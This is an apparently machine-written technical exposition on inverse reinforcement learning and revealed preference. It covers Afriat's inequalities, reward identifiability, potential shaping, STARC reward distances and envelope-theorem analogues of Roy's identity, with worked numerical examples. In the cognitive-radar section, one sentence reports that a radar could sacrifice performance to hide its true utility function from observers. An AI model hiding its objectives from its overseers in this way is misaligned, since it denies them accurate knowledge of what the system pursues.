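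The number uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought in observation t, and λᵗ corresponds to the marginal utility of income. Suppose the shopper has a smooth, concave utility function. The function never rises above its tangent at xᵗ, so the utility of xˢ is at most uᵗ plus the sum, over all goods, of the marginal utility at xᵗ times the difference in quantity. At the best bundle, the marginal utilities equal λᵗ times the prices, as in the derivation of Roy's identity, so this sum equals λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ). Here pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is the difference in cost in dollars, and λᵗ converts it into utils.

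How closely do purchases determine these multipliers? Suppose the analyst has just two observations of the shopper with $100. They buy 25 units of good 1 and 10 of good 2 when good 1 costs $2, and 6.25 and 10 units when it costs $8. At the old prices, the second bundle costs $37.50 less than the first. At the new prices, the first bundle costs $150 more than the second. Afriat's inequalities become

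37.5 λ(old) ≤ u(old) − u(new) ≤ 150 λ(new)

The multiplier after the price rise must therefore be at least a quarter of the multiplier before it. There is no upper limit. The following utility functions all produce exactly the same purchases at all prices and incomes:

| Utility function | Marginal utility of income at $2 | At $8 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/(x₁x₂) | 0.00008 | 0.00032 | 4 |
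| ln(x₁x₂) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| √(x₁x₂) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 1/2 |
| x₁x₂ | 5 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| (x₁x₂)² | 2,500 | 156.25 | 1/16 |

The last function violates the lower limit of a quarter even though it explains the purchases perfectly. It can do so because it isn't concave. Afriat's inequalities describe concave utility functions, and concavity is a convention that no purchase could contradict. The limit on the multipliers therefore comes partly from that convention.

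More data would narrow this freedom but not remove it. If the analyst knew this shopper's demand at all prices and incomes and still required utility to be concave, the lower limit on the ratio would rise to one half. This is because doubling both quantities doubles √(x₁x₂), so any concave function with the same ranking must be a concave transformation of it. The ratio would still have no upper limit, since a more sharply concave transformation can make it arbitrarily large. Dziewulski and colleagues report that GARP remains the right test even with infinitely many observations.

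According to the same survey, purchase records in empirical studies very often violate GARP. The most common measure of how badly is Afriat's efficiency index. A purchase is counted as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the coffee-and-bread shopper above, the index is 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 80 percent of the chosen one.

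### Inverse reinforcement learning with known budgets

Some engineers use Afriat's theorem to recover a utility function from observed choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) consider an enemy radar that adapts its operation to what it is tracking. To predict what the radar will do, the observer wants to know whether it is maximising some utility function and, if so, which one.

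In one application, a radar divides its time among several drones that the observer controls. The fraction of time it spends on each drone corresponds to a quantity. The drone's price is a measure of how precisely the radar can already predict its movements, which the observer can change by making the drone manoeuvre more or less erratically. The radar multiplies each fraction of time by the drone's price, and its budget limits the sum of these products. By varying the manoeuvres and recording how the radar responds, the observer collects the same kind of data as an economist who watches a shopper at different prices, and can check whether the data satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

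Krishnamurthy and colleagues state that the recovered utility function is ordinal and that the observer doesn't need to know the size of the budget. Afriat's inequalities contain only the costs of the observed responses, and a radar that prefers more of everything uses up its whole budget. The observer does need to know the prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) includes an extension to budgets that aren't straight lines, taken from earlier work by Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli. In that extension, the observer must know the shape of each budget.

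Since so many utility functions fit, Krishnamurthy considers a single best-fitting estimate unhelpful and recovers a set of functions instead. An analyst who needs one function can take the centre of the set of numbers uᵗ and λᵗ that satisfy the inequalities, but this is again a normalisation. To predict the response to a new budget, Krishnamurthy keeps every response consistent with GARP. This can leave a wide range. Suppose the analyst has the two observations above and the shopper now has $250 while good 1 still costs $8. The shopper can just afford the 25 units of good 1 and 10 of good 2 they originally bought. Buying more than 25 units of good 1 would violate GARP, so the prediction is anything from 0 to 25 units, while the shopper actually buys 15.6.

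Krishnamurthy describes how a radar could make its true utility function harder to find with such methods. It would sacrifice a little performance so that its responses only barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities for that function. Even without deception, errors in measuring the responses can make a utility maximiser appear inconsistent, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a statistical test that allows for these errors.

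Krishnamurthy argues that this approach generalises classical inverse reinforcement learning. It tests whether the agent maximises anything instead of assuming it does, lets the observer vary the agent's circumstances, and allows responses that vary continuously. Varying the budgets corresponds to watching an agent in several environments. But the approach doesn't cover how choices affect the future. The radar solves a separate problem in each period, and its utility depends only on its response in that period, so any increasing transformation of that utility leaves its best response unchanged. The manager in the engine example adds up rewards over several years, so the ordinal result for the radar doesn't apply to the manager's reward function.

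## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour?

Increasing transformations that leave a shopper's purchases unchanged can change the behaviour of an agent that adds up its rewards. Suppose the agent can have either a reward of 1 now and 1 next year, or 1.8 now and 0 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 1.9 and the second 1.8, so the agent takes the first. Squaring the rewards turns 0, 1 and 1.8 into 0, 1 and 3.24, which preserves their order. The first option is still worth 1.9, but the second is now worth 3.24, so the agent switches to the second.

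Chance has the same effect. A certain reward of 1 beats an even chance of 1.8 or 0, which is worth 0.9 on average. Squaring the rewards leaves the certain one at 1 but raises the gamble's average to 1.62, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

The shopper's utility function assigns a value to a whole bundle. The closest equivalent for the agent is the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. If nothing happened by chance, any increasing transformation of the return would leave the best choice unchanged. Squaring is one such transformation when returns are never negative, but there is usually no reward function that produces the squared returns, because squaring each reward and adding the results doesn't generally give the square of the total.

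An observer could still collect purely ordinal data by asking someone which of two stretches of behaviour is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied error-free comparisons of this kind between stretches of any length. They proved that a change to the reward can preserve all the comparisons only if it preserves the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero (rewards for impossible steps can change freely). Zero must stay fixed because a step with no reward leaves the total unchanged. In some environments every change of this kind preserves the comparisons, and in others only multiplication by a positive number does. Skalse and colleagues add that such data are not enough to find the best policy where chance plays a part. For example, someone's ranking of outcomes worth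 0, 1 and 1.8 does not reveal whether they would take the gamble above.

### What a ranking of policies determines

Choices between gambles reveal more about a utility function than choices between certain outcomes do. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility. These preferences determine the utility function up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies it by a positive number and adds a constant, so the function is cardinal. This is because, for any outcome between the best and the worst, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility must then lie a fraction p of the way from the worst outcome's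 utility to the best's, whatever numbers those two have.

A complete ranking of policies works in much the same way. In the engine example, a manager who starts with a sound engine earns 16 under the best policy and 0 under the worst, which is to replace the engine every year. Never replacing it earns 14.67, which is 11/12 of the way from worst to best. The ranking doesn't include these numbers, but it does show that never replacing the engine ties with another policy, which keeps a sound engine with probability 44/49 (about 0.9) and always replaces a worn one. This other policy has the same occupancy measure as a lottery, drawn once at the start, that gives the best policy with probability 11/12 and the worst with probability 1/12. Any reward function that ranks all policies in the same order must reproduce the tie, so it must also put never replacing the engine 11/12 of the way from worst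 to best.

The argument works because a policy's value is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Mixing the occupancies of different policies therefore mixes their values in the same proportions. Skalse and Abate (2024) use this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if the policy values under one are a positive affine transformation of those under the other.

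They also point out that the parallel with von Neumann and Morgenstern is incomplete, because policies can't produce every lottery over trajectories. A ranking of policies therefore contains less information than a ranking of lotteries. In their example, an agent earns a reward only for taking one particular action in one particular state. It gets 1 if it then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a certain other state. Swapping these amounts doesn't change the ranking of policies in any environment, because the better policy is still the one with the higher occupancy for that action. But the swap would reverse a direct choice between the two outcomes.

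### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number. Adding a constant to the return is less straightforward, because there are many ways to spread the constant over the steps. Andrew Ng and colleagues described these ways in 1999 and called them potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by

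r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, so the return of every trajectory from that state changes by the same amount.

Suppose a worn engine has a potential of 4 and a sound one has a potential of 0. With the discount factor of one half, the manager's rewards become:

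| Engine | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Keep | 10 | 11 |
| Sound | Replace | 0 | 0 |
| Worn | Keep | 2 | 0 |
| Worn | Replace | 0 | −4 |

From a sound engine, the best policy still earns 16 and never replacing still earns 14.67. From a worn engine, every policy earns 4 less than before. Adding the same constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. For example, a potential of −6 in both states adds 3 to every reward and 6 to every return.

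The shaped rewards also have a different order. Originally, keeping a worn engine had a higher reward than replacing a sound one, but now both rewards are 0. If the potential of a worn engine were 10, the reward for keeping it would be −3 and the order would be reversed. So a ranking of policies determines the ratios of differences between policy values, but not which of two single-step rewards is larger. By contrast, the shopper's choices reveal exactly the order of the bundles.

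Skalse and Abate prove that only potential shaping has this effect on returns. Suppose the returns under two reward functions differ by the same constant on every trajectory from one state. Consider any other state that the agent could reach after n steps. The first n steps contribute a fixed part of the total difference, and the total is the same whatever the agent does next, so the returns from the second state onward must also differ by a constant. The second state's potential is minus that constant. If scaling is also allowed, it follows that positive affine transformations of the return correspond exactly to positive scaling and potential shaping of the reward. For lotteries that mix several starting states, Skalse and colleagues add the condition that all of those states have the same potential.

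One more change preserves behaviour if the reward depends on the next state. Within a single environment, only the average reward over the possible next states affects a policy's value, so the rewards for individual next states can change as long as the average doesn't. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. It doesn't arise for the manager, whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

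### What one policy reveals

Observers rarely have a complete ranking. They usually see one policy, and how much it reveals depends on whether the agent's choices are noisy.

If the agent always takes the best action, the observer learns only which action is best in each state. Skalse and Abate describe all the rewards that fit this behaviour. Each state's value can be any number, as long as the rewards make the best actions achieve exactly these values and all other actions fall short. In the engine example, the values are 16 for a sound engine and 8 for a worn one. Even with these values fixed, the reward for replacing a sound engine could be anything below 8.

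This leaves much of the ranking of policies open. If the reward for keeping a worn engine were −100 instead of 2, the best policy would be the same, but never replacing the engine would earn −53.3 instead of 14.67, making it worse than replacing the engine every year. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards with the same best policies but different rankings exist in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions. Recorded behaviour can reveal even less than the policy does, because the agent may never visit some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states is almost unconstrained. It only has to be low enough that, after counting the reward lost in getting there, the agent still has no reason to go.

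The set of possible rewards is much smaller for a noisy agent. In the usual model, entropy regularisation, the agent maximises the expected discounted total of its rewards plus a bonus for randomness. In each state, the bonus is the noise scale λ times the entropy of the agent's choice probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A larger λ makes these probabilities more even, and as λ approaches zero the agent approaches one that always takes the best action.

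Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onward, including the bonus. The agent then takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp( [r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ )

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities and γ, and Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known too. That leaves V. They prove that the observer can put any function v in its place, and that the resulting reward always leads to the observed policy. To prove this, they have to show that the agent's values under the new reward really are v. The values must satisfy

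V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( [r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]] / λ )

If we substitute v for V and use the reward built from v, the right-hand side becomes v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the choice probabilities. These probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and v is a solution. Cao and colleagues show that it is the only solution by considering the largest amount by which another solution could exceed v. The equation implies that this amount is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the amount can't be positive. The same argument rules out a solution below v.

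The economists Magnac and Thesmar established this result earlier, in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite sets of states and actions to more general sets, including continuous ones.

### Three rewards for one policy

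Suppose an agent is in one of two states, A or B, and can stay where it is or move to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9 and the noise scale is 1. An observer sees the agent move from A to B with probability 0.8 and stay in B with probability 0.8. The agent seems to like being in B.

The simplest choice for v is zero in both states, which makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability. If v is instead 0 in A and 10 in B, the reward for moving from A is −0.22 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22, and the reward for moving from B is −1.61 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 8.39. The last column of the table uses the economists' usual normalisation, which sets the reward for staying to zero. This requires v to be 16.09 in A and 2.23 in B.

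| State | Action | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 10) | Reward if staying pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| A | Move | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 | 13.86 |
| B | Stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |
| B | Move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 | −13.86 |

We can check the second reward function by adding the discounted value of the next state to each reward. In A, this gives −1.61 for staying and −9.22 + 9 = −0.22 for moving. The exponentials of these numbers, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to 1, so the value of A is log 1 = 0, as assumed, and the agent moves with probability 0.8. In B, staying gives 0.78 + 9 = 9.78 and moving gives 8.39. Subtracting the value of B, which is 10, gives −0.22 and −1.61, so the agent stays with probability 0.8. The first reward function gives the same probabilities directly, since every state has value zero under it.

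The three reward functions suggest very different motives. Under the first, the agent moves from A because moving is less unpleasant than staying. Under the second, moving from A has a much lower immediate reward than staying, but the agent usually moves because B has a value of 10. In both states, the action it usually takes has the lower immediate reward. Under the third, A has a higher value than B, but the agent usually leaves A because leaving it has a reward of 13.86, while leaving B has a reward of −13.86. So we can't tell from the policy which state is more valuable to the agent, or which action in a state has the higher immediate reward.

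All three reward functions give the same difference in discounted total between any two paths of equal length with the same start and end. For example, an agent starting in A can move to B and back, or stay in A for two steps. Under the first reward function, the round trip has a discounted total of −0.22 − 0.9 × 1.61 = −1.67, and staying twice has −3.06, a difference of 1.39. The other two reward functions also give a difference of 1.39. This is because any two reward functions in the table differ only by potential shaping, which changes the totals of both paths by the same amount. When λ is known, the policy identifies differences of this kind.

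All three columns give the observed actions the same probability, so fitting a reward to those actions cannot single out one of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes its objective as unchanged by such differences in reward and adds a normalisation that selects one reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to define the reward it estimates, and proves how accurately that reward can be estimated from a limited amount of data.

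Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly choose a constant v, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about immediate rewards. This assumption adds little, since the rewards it gives in the first column are just the logarithms of the observed probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that restricting a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning to rewards of this type is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the demonstrations.

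### Counting the unknowns

With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. Cao and colleagues point out that the difference is n, one unknown for each state. In the two-state example, the two unknowns are the values of A and B.

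If the noise scale λ is also unknown, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either. Doubling λ and all the rewards leaves every probability the same, because the formula for the policy depends only on their ratio. The first column of the table could therefore also be −3.22, −0.45, −0.45 and −3.22, with λ = 2. The only exception is an agent that takes all actions equally often, because its behaviour fits a reward of zero everywhere, which stays the same when scaled.

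| What the observer knows | What remains open | Free numbers in the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| The best action in each state | A value for each state, and how far the other actions fall short | 4, within limits |
| A noisy policy, with λ known | A value for each state | 2 |
| A noisy policy, with λ unknown | A value for each state, and the scale | 3 |
| The ranking of all policies | A potential for each state, and the scale | 3 |

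The last two rows leave the same set of rewards, so one noisy policy can reveal as much as a ranking of every policy the agent could follow. Skalse and Abate conclude that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the reward in the same environment. This depends on the agent choosing as the model assumes, which they consider unrealistic for people. They prove the same result for Boltzmann rationality, another common model of noisy choice, in which the agent ignores its own future randomness.

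The changes to a reward function that preserve a noisy policy differ from the changes to a utility function that preserve a shopper's choices. The reward function can be scaled only by a constant factor, but it can also be shifted by a different amount in each state.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

This freedom makes it hard to judge how close a learned reward is to the true one. The obvious measure, Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), can be misleading. The first two reward functions in the table are 13.5 apart but lead to the same policy. If we multiply the first one by 0.01, the result is only 0.05 away from its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

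Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid both problems by standardising the rewards before comparing them. (The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison.) The first step removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution by mapping all rewards that differ only in these ways to a single representative. One method is to choose any policy, calculate the value Vπ(s) of following it from each state, and replace the reward by

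r(s, a) − Vπ(s) + γE[Vπ(s′)]

Potential shaping with Φ lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), which exactly offsets the change in the reward.

If the chosen policy in the two-state example is always to stay, the value of each state is ten times the reward for staying there once. Under the first reward function, the values are −16.09 in A and −2.23 in B, so the new reward for moving from A is −0.22 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86. Under the second, the values are −16.09 and 7.77, and the new reward is −9.22 + 16.09 + 0.9 × 7.77, which is again 13.86. Completing the calculation turns both reward functions into the last column of the table, so this method can select the economists' normalisation as a representative.

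The second step divides the result by its norm, a measure of its overall size. The Euclidean norm of 0, 13.86, 0 and −13.86 is 19.6, so the standardised reward is 0, 0.71, 0 and −0.71. A noise scale of 2 would double both the numbers and the norm, so the division would give the same result. Roy's identity also removes a scale by division, but it divides by the marginal utility of income, which can vary with prices and income, whereas the norm is a single number for the whole reward function. The order of the steps matters because shaping also changes the norm. Dividing first would give the three columns of the table different scales, and the first step would no longer map them to the same representative.

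The last step is to take half the Euclidean distance between the standardised rewards. The result ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. If the chosen policy is to always stay, the reward of the agent in the example is 0.38 away from that of an agent rewarded only for moving from A.

Geometrically, a reward function affects the ranking of policies only along directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ. The first step removes all other directions. In the two-state example, this reduces four dimensions to two. Dividing by the norm then leaves a point on a circle, so a single angle describes what remains of the reward.

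The angle is useful because it bounds the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose a developer replaces one policy with another that scores at least as well under the learned reward. The regret is how much value this loses under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure that bounds regret in this way must agree with theirs to within constant factors.

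Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, also ignore differences in shaping and scale, but not differences due to S′-redistribution. The EPIC paper includes a bound on regret for optimal policies, but the DARD paper doesn't. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret as they define it, and in their experiments STARC distances could track the largest regret much more closely than EPIC or DARD did. EPIC's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. STARC distances do, so a distance of zero guarantees that two reward functions rank policies the same way only in the environment used to calculate it.

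## Is there a version of Roy's identity for an agent that maximises reward?

An agent that adds up rewards faces no prices, but its rewards can play a similar role. Just as a one-cent price rise costs a shopper about a cent per unit bought, a small increase in the reward for an action gains the agent about that amount each time it takes the action. The derivative of the agent's best value with respect to that reward is therefore the action's occupancy, the expected number of times the agent takes it. Roy's identity also divides by the marginal utility of income, but a similar division is needed here only if the agent has prices to pay and a limited budget.

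### Differentiating with respect to the reward

Write r(s, a) for the reward and d(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s. Since a policy's value is the sum of its occupancies multiplied by the rewards, the best value from a given start is

V(r) = max Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where the maximum is over all the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats this set as a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and defines how far a given occupancy measure falls short of the best one. The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting state determine the polytope, and the reward doesn't affect it.

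If d stays fixed, the derivative of the sum with respect to r(s, a) is just d(s, a). By the envelope theorem, the change in the best policy has no first-order effect, so if the best occupancy measure d\* is unique,

∂V/∂r(s, a) = d\*(s, a)

In the engine example, the manager's best policy is to keep a sound engine (occupancy 1.6) and replace a worn one (occupancy 0.4), for a value of 16. Raising the reward for keeping a sound engine from 10 to 10.1 adds 0.16 to this value, and raising the reward for replacing a worn engine from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.04. Raising the reward for keeping a worn engine from 2 to 2.1 adds nothing, because the manager never keeps one.

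*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) proves a version of this for rewards that depend on parameters. The derivative of the optimal value with respect to a parameter equals what an optimal policy, held fixed, would earn if the derivative of the reward were itself the reward. This holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero.

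The derivative needs no division because the value and the reward have the same units. Doubling every reward doubles the value but leaves the derivative unchanged. In this respect the agent resembles the firm in Hotelling's lemma, with visits to states and actions as its products and rewards as their prices.

Potential shaping also cancels out, because it shifts the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The shaped rewards for the engine (11, 0, 0 and −4) again give derivatives of 1.6 and 0.4.

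The two results have different uses in practice. An economist can observe price changes, but someone observing an agent does not know its reward, so cannot raise it by a tenth and record the response. The observer can instead propose a reward, use the derivative to find the behaviour it would produce, and compare that with what the agent did.

### What happens at a tie

If the reward for keeping a worn engine is exactly 4, the manager has two best policies:

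| Policy | Keep sound | Keep worn | Replace worn | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a worn engine | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Never replace | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 16 |

The value has a kink where the reward for keeping a worn engine equals 4. Below that point the value stays at 16, and above it the value rises at a rate of 0.67. At the kink, the manager could follow either policy or any mixture of the two, so the occupancy for keeping a worn engine can be anything from 0 to 0.67, which are also the slopes on either side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as Danskin's form of the envelope theorem, in which a unique best choice reduces the interval of slopes to a single derivative. The shopper who was indifferent between two brands of coffee had a range of possible purchases for the same reason.

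Between kinks, the value is linear in the rewards and the occupancies don't change, so a policy without noise reveals little about the rewards. For example, any reward below 4 for keeping a worn engine puts the manager on the same linear piece, with the same occupancies.

### Choice probabilities as derivatives

Noise smooths out the kinks. Suppose someone chooses once from several options, and the utility of option j is a fixed part cⱼ plus a random shock that the chooser sees but the observer doesn't. Let S be the expected utility of the best option, averaged over the shocks. The Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem states that

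∂S/∂cⱼ = the probability of choosing j

To see why, suppose the person chooses option 2 a fifth of the time, and c₂ rises by 0.01. Whenever they would have chosen option 2 anyway, they gain 0.01. Otherwise they gain nothing, unless the change makes them switch to option 2. A switch gains at most 0.01 and happens only when the options were within 0.01 of each other, so switches add only a second-order amount to the average gain. The average gain is therefore about a fifth of 0.01, or 0.002.

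In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) state the theorem for shocks that have a continuous density and can take any value. The most common choice is the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. With independent Gumbel shocks of scale 1, S is log Σ exp(cⱼ) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to cⱼ is exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cₖ). This is the logit model, which has the same form as the formula for a noisy policy.

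*Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice* (Bhattacharya, 2018) calls the theorem "the closest parallel to Roy's Identity for discrete choice". Methods based on Roy's identity don't work for individual discrete choices, because a person's demand for, say, a college place jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly with price. The theorem avoids this problem by averaging over the shocks.

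The result also holds without random shocks. Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, consider a person who picks the choice probabilities directly to maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends on those probabilities. If the penalty is strictly convex and meets some technical conditions, there is a unique best set of probabilities, equal to the gradient of the maximum. Some of these penalties give certain options a probability of exactly zero, which the logit model can't do.

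### Adding a price and an income

The theorem differentiates with respect to utility, whereas Roy's identity uses prices and income. To bring these in, suppose a commuter with $20 a day can take a bus for $4 or a taxi for $12. Let the utility of option j be

cⱼ + α(m − pⱼ) + shock

where m is income, pⱼ is the fare, and α is the utility of each dollar left over. With Gumbel shocks of noise scale λ and mean zero, expected maximum utility is

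V = λ log Σ exp( [cⱼ + α(m − pⱼ)] / λ )

Let Pⱼ be the probability of choosing option j. Differentiating gives ∂V/∂pⱼ = −αPⱼ. An extra dollar of income is worth α whichever option the commuter takes, so ∂V/∂m = α. Dividing as in Roy's identity gives

Pⱼ = −(∂V/∂pⱼ) / (∂V/∂m)

Suppose the commuter takes the taxi on one day in five and α is 0.5. A higher taxi fare then lowers V at a rate of 0.1 per dollar, extra income raises it at a rate of 0.5 per dollar, and the quotient is 0.2. The division cancels α, just as it cancels the marginal utility of income for the shopper.

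This works only because a dollar has the same utility after either ride. Suppose instead that the utility of the money left over is proportional to its logarithm. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much after a taxi ride, which leaves $8, as after a bus ride, which leaves $16. If the commuter still takes the taxi one day in five, the quotient is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3

This is now the daily payment, per dollar of fare increase, that would keep the commuter's average utility the same, rather than the probability of taking the taxi. Exact compensation for a one-dollar increase would be a dollar on taxi days and nothing on bus days, or 20 cents a day on average. Bhattacharya sets the theorem aside because the compensation that maintains average utility differs from the average of the individual compensations, unless utility is linear in money.

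The observer can check whether this problem arises. *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models* (Bhattacharya, 2020) proves that choice probabilities don't depend on income if and only if the effects of prices are symmetric across options. They aren't symmetric in the logarithmic example, where a small rise in the taxi fare increases the probability of taking the bus twice as much as an equal rise in the bus fare increases the probability of taking the taxi.

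### Two explanations of the same noisy behaviour

Economists and computer scientists extend the logit model to sequential choice in different ways. In dynamic discrete choice, each action's reward includes a random shock in every period. The agent sees the current shocks and picks the best action given them, so its choices look random only to an observer, who doesn't see them. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, there are no shocks, and the agent randomises because it gets a bonus for entropy.

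Kang's proof that the two are equivalent takes the shocks to be independent Gumbel variables with scale 1 and mean zero, and sets the weight on entropy to 1 as well. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. In the economists' version, the value of a state is the average, over the shocks, of the largest Q(s, a) plus shock. For Gumbel shocks this is log Σ exp Q(s, a). In the other version, the agent chooses probabilities πₐ to maximise

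Σ πₐ Q(s, a) − Σ πₐ log πₐ

At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log πₐ is the same for every action, so πₐ is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting these probabilities gives log Σ exp Q(s, a) again. Both versions therefore calculate the value of a state from Q in the same way. The resulting equations for Q have only one solution, so both versions have the same Q and the same policy.

In the economists' version, the entropy is the average shock of the action the agent takes. The agent takes an unlikely action only when that action's shock is unusually large. When the agent takes an action, the shock is on average minus the logarithm of that action's probability. In the two-state example, this is 0.22 for the usual action, which has probability 0.8, and 1.61 for the other. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.50, which is the entropy of the policy in that state.

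If the mean of the shocks isn't zero, all values shift by a constant and the policy stays the same. Rawat and Rust write both models with a general noise scale, and the two models match whenever the scale of the shocks equals the weight on entropy.

Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, since it isn't clear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one answer, from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but point out that it covers only a single choice. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so records of behaviour can't show which is right.

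### Slope and curvature of the noisy value

The envelope result also holds for the noisy sequential agent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, for problems with a fixed number of steps, that the derivative of the best value (including the entropy bonus) with respect to the reward is the occupancy measure of the noisy policy. Changing the reward also changes the policy and its entropy, but the policy was already optimal, so re-optimising it has no first-order effect on the value. The entropy bonus makes the best policy unique, so the best value has no kinks as the reward changes.

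The same calculation works with discounting. In the two-state example, the expected discounted number of moves from A to B is 2.24 for an agent that starts in A, so raising the reward for that move by 0.01 raises the agent's value by about 0.0224.

The second derivative of the value measures how much the occupancies respond to the reward. If the reward for moving from A rises by 0.1, the occupancy of that move rises from 2.24 to about 2.30, so the value curves upwards. But gradually changing the first reward function in the table of three rewards into the second leaves all the occupancies unchanged, so the value follows a straight line. It stays at 0 for an agent that starts in A and rises from 0 to 10 for one that starts in B.

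Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this is true in general when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so observing it can't distinguish them, if and only if the best value has zero curvature (is a straight line) in the direction from one to the other.

The matrix of second derivatives corresponds to the Slutsky matrix in economics, which contains the second derivatives of the expenditure function. Both are symmetric, so for the agent, raising the reward for one action changes the occupancy of a second action as much as raising the reward for the second changes the occupancy of the first. The signs are opposite because the shopper minimises spending while the agent maximises reward, so a higher reward for an action never makes the agent take it less often.

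### Fitting a reward to behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the envelope result each time it adjusts a reward. The developer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and number of hills on a route. A feature count is the expected discounted total of a feature over a trajectory. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of the best value with respect to a feature's weight is that feature's predicted count under the current weights.

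Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define the loss to minimise as the best value under the current weights, minus the reward those weights give to the observed behaviour. Its derivative with respect to each weight is the predicted feature count minus the observed one. A weight should therefore rise if the observed count is higher than predicted, and fall if it is lower. The fit is complete when the counts match. The developer does not have to calculate how the policy responds to the weights.

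We can try this on the two-state agent, using the discounted time it spends in B as the only feature. The agent starts in A, and its observed discounted time in B is 7.2. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that the agent chooses at random, which gives 4.5. The observed value is 2.7 higher, so the weight should rise. The two values match when the weight is 1.54, and the model then predicts exactly the observed policy of moving to B or staying there with probability 0.8.

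This reward, 1.54 for each period in B and nothing in A, differs from the three rewards in the earlier table only by potential shaping. The procedure gives a single answer because the developer assumed that only time in B matters. That assumption is a normalisation, though it might also be true.

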